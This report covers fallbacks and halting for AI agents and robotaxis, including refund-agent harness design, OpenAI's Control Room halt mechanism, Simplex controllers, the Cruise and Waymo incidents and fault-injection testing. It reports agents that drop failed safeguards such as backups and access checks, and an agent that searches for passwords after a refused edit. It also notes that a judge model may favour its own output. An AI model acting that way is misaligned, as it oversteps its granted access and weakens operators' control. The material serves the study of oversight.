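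Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool to ask for help in only 19.7% of the runs that needed it. It still rarely exhausted its budget, because it usually submitted its work as unverified. Labeling the work this way is honest, but it doesn't alert anyone to the blocker they need to remove.

For this model, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the harness. When tool results matched a known pattern, such as a refused edit followed by a refused change to the same folder's permissions, ordinary code reminded the agent to consider what it could still do and gave it a partly completed request for help. On a new set of tasks, the rate of accepted requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. A script then removed the blocker so the agent could continue, and the rate of completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The monitor made no significant difference on tasks without blockers.

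The refund agent's harness could use a similar rule. If the provider rejects three different refunds in a row because the account is closed, the harness should stop offering the payment tool and alert the finance team.

Many requests for help still left out something the recipient needed. The language model GPT-5.6 Terra judged 3,149 tickets and rated nearly all of them as fully describing the blocker and the help required. But 35.7% only partly described the agent's own progress, such as which changes it had saved and whether it had tested them. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its highest marks to tickets it had written itself. It was not told who wrote each ticket, but its scores may have been biased toward its own style, so the comparison between models is weaker evidence than the overall pattern.

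A harness can fill much of this gap without relying on the model. It already records every tool call, so it can attach a list to each ticket showing which actions completed, which failed and which have an unknown outcome. For a refund, "£40 requested at 14:00, outcome unknown, key refund-7731" is more useful to an employee than a polite summary of the conversation.

### Safeguards lost during recovery

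An agent that works around a blocker may appear to have succeeded even though it skipped something important. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (November 2026), Ma, Li and colleagues studied what happens when a protective step fails, such as backing up a file before changing it or checking access before reading a database. They found that agents sometimes continued without the protection and still completed the task, so the result alone would not have revealed the problem.

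An agent can drop a safeguard while using only ordinary tools, so this problem differs from choosing a tool with needlessly wide powers. The agent did not reliably stop when told that the protective step had failed.

Ma and colleagues used software outside the model to check that the required protection was in place immediately before each sensitive action, whichever route the agent had taken. They observed no lost protections with these checks. The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the checks, so an agent with another way to reach the same file or account could still avoid them.

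Blocking alone left some legitimate tasks unfinished. Some models completed more of them when the software also showed which condition was missing and how to meet it. In the shop, the payment tool should refuse any refund without a current result from the fraud check, even if the agent has restarted the case or switched to another procedure. When it refuses, the tool should also show whether the agent can run the check again or has to hand over the case.

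### People as a fallback

Designs for agents often end with handing over to a person, but people are not always available or right. Li's simulations come close to assuming that they are. The simulated operator answered after 15 minutes and could see what had really happened to every failed request. When agents couldn't check a service's records, the strongest models asked this operator in 87% of the relevant runs. Duplicates were less common for these services (13%) than for comparable services whose records the agents could check (28% to 31%). A real employee would probably have to contact the payment provider and might see the same incomplete records as the agent.

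Response times also depend heavily on how busy people are. In the simplest queueing model, cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and one employee can resolve an average of μ per hour. The average time from a case's arrival to its resolution, in hours, is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

Suppose the employee can resolve 12 cases an hour. If 6 arrive each hour, a case takes 10 minutes on average, including the wait. With 10 it takes 30 minutes, and with 11 it takes an hour. At 12 or more, the queue keeps growing. A team that looks efficient because everyone is always busy therefore has little spare capacity when more cases arrive than usual.

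Poor tickets also take up the employee's time. If 8 cases arrive each hour and each takes 5 minutes to handle, the average time to resolution, including the wait, is 15 minutes. If 35.7% of tickets omit the agent's progress and take 10 minutes, the average handling time rises to 6.8 minutes and the employee can resolve only 8.8 cases an hour. The formula then gives an average time to resolution of about 70 minutes, even though cases arrive at the same rate. Needless handovers have a similar effect, so it makes sense to let the agent retry a harmless lookup before it asks for help.

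A single fault can also cause many failures at once. If the payment provider goes down and the agent hands 300 refunds to staff, one employee would need 25 hours to work through them. The harness should detect the shared cause, send one alert, and hold the refunds until the provider recovers. It can then settle most of them by retrying the requests with their original keys.

Employees' attention is also limited, and attackers can wear it down with repeated requests. The shop should therefore ask employees to review only actions that are hard to reverse and let code handle the rest. An employee who reviews three unusual refunds a day will probably check each one more carefully than one who reviews three hundred routine ones.

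A handover also needs a plan for when nobody responds. After four hours, for example, the harness could alert a manager and give the customer a new estimate. It should not pay or refuse just because time has run out, since nobody has made either decision. Waiting is harder for a robotaxi because its remote staff may have to respond while the car is in traffic.

### Accepting a failed task

Developers can also try to make models more likely to stop. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document is meant to guide Microsoft's models from 2027, so nobody can measure its effect yet.

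This priority makes sense for the behaviour that Chen and colleagues found, because an agent that searches for passwords after a refused edit has put finishing its task above the limits on its access. But the agent still has to recognise which barriers are rules. An error message doesn't show whether someone protected a folder on purpose or by accident, so the operator has to tell the agent which barriers it may remove, and the agent should treat the others as rules.

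Even when an agent is right to give up, the harness should bring the case to a named outcome, because the agent may already have sent a payment.

### Halting a job from outside

An operator sometimes has to stop an agent that does not stop by itself. OpenAI built a central halt system for its research infrastructure, where it trains and tests models and uses them to process data. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, lists the system with sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring as ways to contain risk.

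The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training and can raise an alert or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and rejects the request if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of rechecking them each time. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay.

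The halt does not depend on the agent's cooperation, since a model can't take another step without producing output. It also fails closed, so if Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room works again. For research, the main loss is time. A shop using the same design would lose its refund agent whenever the halt system failed, which is acceptable if employees can take over the urgent cases.

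If the refund agent calls a tool every five seconds, it could make seven more calls in the thirty-five seconds before the halt takes effect. The shop can block payments during this delay by also withdrawing the agent's access to the payment tool, since the harness can check permission on every call.

Neither measure cancels a request the agent has already sent. If an employee halts the agent at 14:00:10, the £40 refund may still be in the provider's queue and go out at 14:02. After any halt, the harness should list all actions that have a checkpoint but no confirmation, mark them "outcome unknown", and resolve each one before anyone restarts the agent.

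## How do vehicles and robots reach a safe state, and when does that do harm?

A refund agent can stay halted for hours while an employee checks its payments, but a car whose planning software fails at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) keeps moving and needs time and road to stop. Engineers who build vehicles and robots therefore try to ensure that the machine can still reach a safe state from wherever it is when something fails.

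### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, lets a machine use a controller that performs well but that nobody can verify, such as a neural network. The computer scientist Lui Sha made the case for it in a 2001 article, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its three parts. An advanced controller normally runs the machine. Engineers certify in advance that a simpler baseline controller keeps the machine within a safe region. A decision module, also certified, switches control to the baseline controller when the machine is about to leave that region.

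Engineers have used the design in remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and aircraft electronics, according to *S3A* (2012). The baseline controller can make the machine safe without stopping it. A fighter jet, for example, can't stop in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how Auto GCAS, a system that prevents crashes into the ground, takes over and performs a predefined roll and pull.

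The decision module has to act while the baseline controller can still succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, such as not touching the vehicle in front. An admissible state is also recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the machine in recoverable states from then on. A car heading at full speed for a wall one metre away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't stop in time.

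Let x be the machine's current state and u the action that the advanced controller proposes. Reach(x, u) is the set of all states the machine could pass through before the next check. The decision module accepts u only if

Reach(x, u) ⊆ R

and otherwise switches to the baseline controller. Suppose the machine starts in R. If the module accepts the action, the machine is still in R at the next check. If the module rejects it, the baseline controller keeps the machine in R, by the definition of R. The same reasoning applies at every later check, so the machine never reaches an inadmissible state. This argument assumes nothing about the advanced controller, which could be proposing actions at random.

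### A car that needs 30 metres to stop

Suppose a car travels at speed v, its brakes take t seconds to respond, and they then slow it at a rate a. It needs this distance to stop:

d = vt + v² / 2a

At 15 m/s, with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s², that is 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres.

A stationary lorry is 32 metres ahead, and the advanced controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds. By the next check, the car would be doing 15.2 m/s and would need 30.7 metres to stop, with only 30.5 metres left. The module therefore rejects the action, even though the car can still stop in time. It would have accepted a steady speed, which would also leave 30.5 metres but require only 30 to stop. If the car had held that speed, the module would have rejected holding it any longer at the next check, and the baseline controller would have stopped the car half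 a metre from the lorry.

The result depends on how accurate the numbers are. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², it needs 45 metres to stop. If the decision module still uses 5 m/s² and starts braking at 30.5 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 34 km/h.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also requires the decision module and the baseline controller to run in every control cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either one can make the machine unsafe. *S3A* describes one remedy, which is to run them on a separate processor.

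Engineers can guard against inaccurate values by assuming worst-case conditions, but then the baseline controller keeps taking over when nothing is wrong. If the module always assumed a wet road, the car would brake 45 metres from every obstacle, even on dry roads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that safe switching depends on how well engineers can describe the states from which the system can recover. Some designs reduce unnecessary caution by combining several backup controllers.

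The hardest assumption to check is that the list of safety constraints is complete. The proof covers only the listed harms. For example, the calculation for the lorry does not account for a car behind or an ambulance that needs the lane.

### Shielding, and why language agents are harder

Shielding applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning agents. Software uses a model of the environment and a formal safety rule to work out which actions could make a violation unavoidable. The shield blocks those actions and leaves the agent free to choose among the others. For example, if a person might step into the square in front of a warehouse robot, the shield removes "forward" and leaves "wait" and "turn". Simplex, by contrast, gives the baseline controller full control until the machine has recovered.

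Both methods need a model of what can happen next, and at least one safe action in every state they allow. Language agents usually have neither. Physics limits where a car can be in 0.1 seconds, but no equation limits what can happen after an agent emails a customer. A monitor such as ProbGuard only estimates the next state from past runs, so it can miss state changes that never occurred in them. It also isn't always safe for an agent to do nothing. If the refund agent tells a customer to post back a coat and then stops responding, the customer is left without the coat or the money.

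The method still works for parts of the job that can be described with ordinary numbers. For refunds, the safe action is to withhold payment. Suppose the shop wants to limit the loss from a runaway agent to £1,000, no refund can exceed £50, and the agent can make seven more payments before a halt takes effect. The agent's "stopping distance" is 7 × £50 = £350, so the harness has to order the halt before suspicious refunds total more than £650.

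### The minimal risk condition

The usual safe state for a self-driving car is the minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for driving automation. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the term means only a "stable stopped" condition intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Despite the name, the risk does not have to be the lowest available, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

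A car that stops in a busy lane could therefore satisfy the definition. Smith, a legal scholar, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has been pushing for four years to add a minimum standard to the definition. He argues that this standard affects how regulators should classify a car. A level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. If a car pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, and waits for remote help, Smith thinks level 3 is arguably the right label.

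IEC 60204-1, a standard for industrial machines, defines three ways to stop: cut the power at once, brake and then cut the power, or brake and keep the power on. The choice depends on the machine. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone, so it may need to kneel first. An arm that is crushing someone's hand should not hold its position, which is why AuthGuard-R reserves emergency actions such as releasing force.

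### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman reconstructed what followed from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

| Time after the car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) and soon ran over her |
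| 1.78 s | It came to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It began to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spun because her body resisted the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connected and saw the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggered a mode that slowed the car to a halt |
| 8.8 s | The car came to its final stop |

The vehicle had dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet, so stopping in response to wheel slip limited the harm, even though the software had not recognised that a person was trapped.

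According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software either pulled the car over after a collision or kept it where it was, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it pulled the car over. Koopman adds that a camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them.

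The fallback caused harm here. Pulling over is reasonable after a scrape on the door, but the software had misjudged the car's state. In the terms of the Simplex proof, a backup controller started from a state outside its recoverable region.

The first impact was a separate failure, in which a fallback came too late. According to the investigators, the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Instead, it sped up slightly.

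Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving. A brief wait would have been enough in this case, since the staff could see and hear what had happened within seconds. He suggests that Cruise's designers may have favoured a quick pullover because people had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. If so, the effort to keep cars from blocking traffic made it more likely that one would move too soon after a collision.

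Cruise's incident team also misclassified the crash at first. It recorded a minor collision 20 minutes after the crash and upgraded it to a major one at the two-hour mark. Cruise kept its fleet running, and its chief executive called the crash an "extremely rare event". California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused all driverless operations two days later. It then recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that the car would have stayed still with the new version.

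Cruise estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a collision would be rare for one car, but a whole industry drives enough miles to make it likely. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports more than 100 million miles of driverless experience. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fault would cause one to ten such collisions in 100 million miles.

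### Waymo in the San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had robotaxis across the affected area. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But at about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

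Waymo (2026) reported in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. In more than 96% of these stops, the car resumed driving by itself. Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so fewer than 1,593 were due to dark signals. The city's transport planning body, SFCTA, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have counted stops as cars.

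The harm was still serious. SFCTA counts 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a vehicle manually, and reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. One was the substation fire that had caused the outage. City dispatchers also struggled to reach Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that they called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

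Waiting for human confirmation is a sensible fallback when a single car is uncertain. It did harm because the same cause made hundreds of cars uncertain, and they all depended on the same people for confirmation.

### How a fleet can overwhelm its helpers

Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 800 cars share ten workers, each of whom can answer 60 requests for help an hour. On a normal day, each car sends one request every two hours. That makes 400 requests an hour, and the workers can handle 600.

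During an outage, each moving car makes four requests an hour. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 150 cars are still moving and requests arrive as fast as they are answered, at 600 an hour (150 × 4). The other 650 cars are stopped in the road, each waiting about 65 minutes for an answer.

Doubling the staff to twenty could keep 300 cars moving, but the other 500 would still be waiting, for about 25 minutes each. With the original ten workers, the queue disappears only if each car requests help less often than once every 80 minutes. Hiring for the peak would leave most of the staff idle on normal days, so a fleet has to reduce the requests that arrive during a shared failure.

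Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives its cars enough context to cross dark signals with fewer requests for a human check. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert. These changes should work well in the next power cut, but they won't help when something nobody has marked, such as thick smoke, affects many cars at once. With fewer human checks, a car that misjudges a dark intersection and proceeds "more decisively", as Waymo puts it, is also more likely to cross when it shouldn't.

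Smith raises two further problems. A local power cut could also bring down the wireless network, leaving remote workers unable to help. Some robotaxis also blocked others, so staff may have to release the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks regulators should control how operators use remote assistance.

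In its February 2026 filing, Waymo argued that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the state commission needed to address in its current rulemaking. That position is hard to accept given the delayed ambulance. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised for the disruption and agreed with the city that operators rely too heavily on first responders to move disabled cars.

### Empty batteries in July 2026

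A car can also lose its fallback if it runs out of power while waiting. After San Francisco's Fourth of July weekend fireworks in 2026, Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that some apparently ran out of power and stopped in the road, and that Waymo's staff and local authorities needed several hours to clear them. The account relies on news reports and social-media videos and doesn't give the number of cars, so it is much weaker evidence than the filing on the power outage.

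If this is right, these cars stopped because they ran out of energy before any planned fallback had moved them off the road. A car with no energy left stops in a place nobody chose and can no longer pull over.

The idea of a recoverable region applies to energy as well as distance. Suppose a car needs 4 kWh to reach its depot, uses 3 kW while standing still, and may spend three hours in a jam. It has to set off with at least 4 + 3 × 3 = 13 kWh. If its software allows for only half an hour of standing, the car may set off with 5.5 kWh and run flat after less than two hours in the jam. The operator would also have to send cars home before the fireworks ended, because returning to the depot is a fallback that doesn't work in gridlock.

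### Closed freeway lanes in November 2026

On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). In one recent incident, three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. In another, a Waymo tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

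Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide and filed a recall that covered its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, then three more on 9 November. The last three matter most because they came after an attempted fix. Wilkins (2026) reports from the recall notice, in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

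Here the problem was a missing fallback. According to the recall notice, the software was "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. If software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, a monitor that relies on the same perception won't detect the error or intervene, even at freeway speed. A second source of information, such as a live map of road closures, could reveal the error if somebody kept the map up to date.

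Once the car recognises the closure, it still needs somewhere to go. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with the same brakes as before, it needs 105 metres to stop. Stopping suddenly in an open lane risks a crash from behind, and driving on through the closure endangers the workers.

Waymo did have a fallback for the whole fleet, which was to stay off freeways. The cars don't have to recognise a closure for this to work, but people have to notice the problem and act. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo had already paused freeway rides once that year, in May. It described more than a dozen incursions in a federal report in June and resumed the rides later in the year. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for that month's recall, and the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones before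 it lifts the ban.

Waymo's cars have failed in a similar way around school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, is investigating whether an earlier software update failed to stop the cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

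### When should a stopped car move again?

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over how its cars behave at intersections where police direct traffic by hand. The recall came after a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a car had followed an officer's directions but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped. The car apparently stopped correctly but moved again too soon. Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November.

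A fallback therefore needs a rule for when to end as well as one for when to start. A Simplex system needs a rule for when to return control to the advanced controller, and a car that has stopped for an officer needs one for when to go. The car should not go just because it has lost sight of the officer. A safer rule would require a signal to proceed, such as a wave from the officer or confirmation from a remote worker, although asking a remote worker adds to the queue of requests.

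The four fallbacks that these cars used or needed all depend on the surroundings:

| Fallback | Does little harm when | Does harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Traffic is slow, or someone may be under the car | Traffic behind is fast, or an ambulance needs the lane |
| Pull over | The kerb is clear and nobody has been hit | Someone is under or beside the car |
| Wait for remote help | One car is uncertain | A whole district loses its traffic lights |
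| Return to the depot | Roads are open and the battery has charge | Traffic has stopped moving |

No single row is the right default for every failure. If the software can't determine which column applies, it should at least avoid actions that make things worse before someone can check. After a collision, that usually means staying still.

### People who stop cars on purpose

Outsiders can also trigger a fallback. In 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A car should stop when it finds an unexplained object in front of its sensors, so the activists exploited a safety feature that worked as intended. A person can also hold a robotaxi and its passenger in place by standing in front of the car.

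Hogan asks what happens if the person directing traffic isn't a police officer and waves the car through a red light. Software can't check a hand gesture the way it checks a digitally signed message. It could, however, obey a signal to stop from almost anyone and require stronger evidence before obeying a signal to go through a red light, because stopping by mistake usually does less harm than running a red light by mistake. But an attacker could easily stop cars again and again, so an operator needs a way to notice when cars keep stopping in one place and to send somebody there.

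### The safety record that Waymo cites

Waymo answers criticism by pointing to its overall record. Potter reports that the company claims its cars, when driving without a human at the wheel, have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury-causing crashes per mile than human-driven vehicles. If these figures are right, replacing the cars with human drivers might reduce the number of stalled cars but injure more people. That is a strong argument for keeping them on the road while Waymo fixes their fallbacks.

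However, the figures count only crashes, so they are a poor measure of the fallbacks. They leave out a car that delays an ambulance for 40 minutes, as well as the closed-lane incidents, because no collision occurred. An average over many millions of miles also hides the risk that hundreds of cars will stop on the same evening.

Measuring that risk requires other numbers, such as how long stopped cars block a lane and the longest wait for remote help when requests peak. Waymo did not tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

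## How are fallbacks tested, and what do the rules require?

Engineers prefer to use fault injection to test fallbacks before an emergency, which means causing failures on purpose to see how a system responds. For example, the shop could cut the connection to its payment provider on a quiet day and check whether the refund agent pays anyone twice.

### Why fallbacks get so little use

The refund agent looks up orders thousands of times a week, so a bug in the lookup tool shows up quickly. The rule for when a provider closes the shop's account may not run for years. In the meantime, developers rename tools, and the employee who was supposed to receive the alert leaves.

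AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes an outage caused by a fallback at Amazon's shop around 2001. The website had started showing shipping speeds next to each product. Every web server kept a local copy of this data, called a cache, because the main database was too slow to answer every request. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This fallback worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. Every server then queried the database at once, which locked it up and took down the whole website. Amazon's warehouses worldwide used the same database, so they stopped too. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

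A test that broke one server's cache would have passed, because the database could easily cope with one extra server.

AWS concludes that it is usually better to make the normal path more reliable, or to keep both paths in constant use. The first option is less helpful for AI, since no amount of spending makes a model right every time. AWS also defines a fallback as another way to get the same result, whereas the refund agent often falls back to not paying. But constant use is good advice here. The shop could send 1% of ordinary requests to staff even when the agent could handle them. At 10,000 conversations a week and £5 per case, this would cost £500 a week, and staff would discover a broken ticket form within a day or so instead of during an outage.

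### A test programme for the refund agent

Testers first trigger one fault for each row of the table that maps the agent's signals to outcomes. They replace the model with a script that returns a chosen reply, so the fault occurs every time. They write down the expected result before the run.

| Row of the mapping | Fault | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent suspended | An employee suspends the agent while a payment request is waiting | Stopped, and no tool runs |
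| 2. Unconfirmed payment | The provider's confirmation disappears, and the customer writes again | Held, with no second payment |
| 3. Run limit | Every order lookup returns "still loading" | Handed to staff at the step limit |
| 4. No reply | The model's server does not answer | At most four attempts, then handed to staff |
| 5. Request declined | A safety classifier steps in after half a sentence | Handed to staff, and the customer never sees the half sentence |
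| 6. Broken reply | A payment request breaks off after "refund 4" | Discarded, with no £4 payment |
| 7. Lookup or message | The agent's message to the customer bounces | The run continues, and the harness does not record the message as received |
| 8. Payment | The model requests £51 for a £15 shirt | Handed to staff, with no payment |
| 9. Normal ending | The model ends its reply without having sent a message | Handed to staff |
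| 10. Anything else | The server gives a reason for ending that is on no list | Handed to staff and logged as "unlisted" |

Faults also need testing in combination. In the storage systems that Yuan and colleagues studied, 77% of failures needed more than one event, but 90% needed no more than three, so testing groups larger than three would probably reveal little more. Ten faults make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, which a script can run overnight. One useful pair is a suspension and a lost payment confirmation. The harness applies the first matching rule, so it stops the agent. When the employee lifts the suspension, the harness should still hold the case because the payment is unconfirmed.

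The order of events also matters. A delayed refund might go through just before or just after the harness checks the provider's records, and ordinary tests might never produce the order that causes a failure. An article in ACM Queue describes deterministic simulation testing, in which the test software controls the timing that would normally vary and can try each order in turn.

The programme should then break the checks themselves. The harness can detect that the fraud check has crashed or hung, but not that it has started to approve everything. To catch the second failure, the shop can send the check an hourly fake refund request that it should reject. The tests need a similar trial. Developers can remove the limit on refund amounts and rerun the test with the £51 request. The test should now fail, because a pass would mean that it does not check the limit.

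Checking error-handling code can reveal some bugs before anyone injects a fault. Yuan and colleagues built a tool that searches this code for simple mistakes, such as handlers that do nothing. It found 143 new bugs and bad practices, which the software's developers confirmed or fixed.

The testers then run load tests, taking the payment provider offline while a script sends as many requests as the shop gets on its busiest day. They watch the staff queue and the usage limit on the backup model, and check whether the harness sends one alert or hundreds. They should also watch the logs, because AWS warns that logging an error is harmless when the error is rare but can slow down or crash a machine when the error is frequent.

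Finally, the people who receive handovers need drills. Staff should know that drills happen but not when. The testers send a realistic case through the normal ticket system, sometimes on a busy afternoon and sometimes at 3 a.m. They note whether anyone picks it up, whether that person can tell from the ticket if money has already moved, and what happens if nobody responds. In one drill, the person on duty should have to halt the agent, since they may never have used its off switch. Drills should run on test accounts so that mistakes don't send real money.

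### What to measure

The most obvious measure is the share of failures that reach the intended outcome. Suppose the shop injects 300 faults, and 291 of them (97%) end as planned. In six others, the harness hands staff a case it should have held, and in the remaining three it sends a payment it should have blocked. The shop should report the six separately from the three, because staff can sort out a misplaced case but may not get the money back.

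An average alone does not show how long it takes to reach the outcome. If 99 handovers take five minutes each and one takes three days, the average is 48 minutes, but no handover took close to that time. A target such as "95% within ten minutes, and all within four hours" is more useful.

False triggers are fallbacks that start when nothing is wrong. The shop has to count them in ordinary traffic, because every fault-injection run contains a fault. If 2% of 10,000 healthy conversations a week trigger a handover, staff receive 200 unnecessary cases each week.

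Harm that happens after a fallback is the easiest to overlook, partly because it is the hardest to measure. The test harness can record a held refund as a success even if the customer is charged an overdraft fee while waiting for the money. Someone has to follow a sample of cases for several weeks to find out how they ended.

The shop should set targets for all four measures together before testing, because an agent that hands every case to staff would do very well on the first measure but would be useless.

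### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the shop injects a fault 300 times and the fallback works every time. If the runs are independent, the same calculation as for unlisted failure modes puts the 95% upper bound on the fallback's failure rate, p, just under 1%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099

For n clean runs, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

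These figures are for a single fault. If the shop spreads its 300 runs evenly over the ten rows of the mapping, each row gets 30 runs and a bound of about 9.5%. It makes sense to use most of the runs on rows where a miss would cause money to be sent.

Runs that repeat the same conversation may not be independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 20 scripted conversations, each repeated 15 times, and the result depends only on the conversation. The shop then has only 20 independent results, and its bound is about 14%. With a scripted model and ordinary code, the repeats may be identical and add no information. Repeating a run helps only if something varies, such as the timing or the real model's choice of words.

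The bound also applies only after the fault has happened. If the provider loses 100 confirmations a week, a 1% failure rate means one mishandled payment a week.

### Faults that nobody thought to inject

The calculation assumes that real faults resemble the injected ones. Let w be the share of real faults that do, m the fallback's failure rate on them, and u its failure rate on all other faults. The overall failure rate is

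wm + (1 − w)u

With w = 90%, m = 1% and u = 30%, the overall failure rate is 3.9%. Ten times as many tests might show that m is only 0.1%, but the overall rate would still be about 3.1%, because nearly all the failures would come from faults that were not on the list.

Testers choose the faults they can imagine, and they often overlook the same ones the developers did. A team that forgot gift cards when it wrote the rules will probably forget them when it writes the tests. The shop can ask people outside the team to choose faults. It can also inject effects without choosing causes, by dropping, delaying, cutting, duplicating or altering whatever passes between two parts of the system. Many unforeseen causes produce one of these effects.

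Past incidents give a rough estimate of w. If the shop had 40 incidents last quarter and 12 of them involved faults that were not on its test list, w is about 70%. The shop should add those faults to the list, though other unlisted faults will probably occur next quarter.

### ReliabilityBench

Chaos engineering injects faults into a whole running system, often at random and sometimes while customers are using it. Netflix popularized it with a program called Chaos Monkey. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) applied the idea to language agents in a simulated environment. The agents worked on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In the runs with faults, the test software disrupted roughly one tool call in six with problems such as timeouts, rate limits (caps on how many requests a service accepts), incomplete data and changed data formats. Code then compared the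 final state of the database with the goal, so no model had to judge the result.

Gupta also reworded the requests, for example by adding irrelevant details or a correction halfway through. With moderate rewording, the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.9% to 88.1%. The shop could likewise test each injected fault with several versions of the customer's message.

The findings on particular faults are weak. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, with 93.75% of tasks completed under rate limits and 98.75% with timeouts. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is 75 successes against 79. If the two faults were equally harmful, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The two models in the benchmark, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also long out of date.

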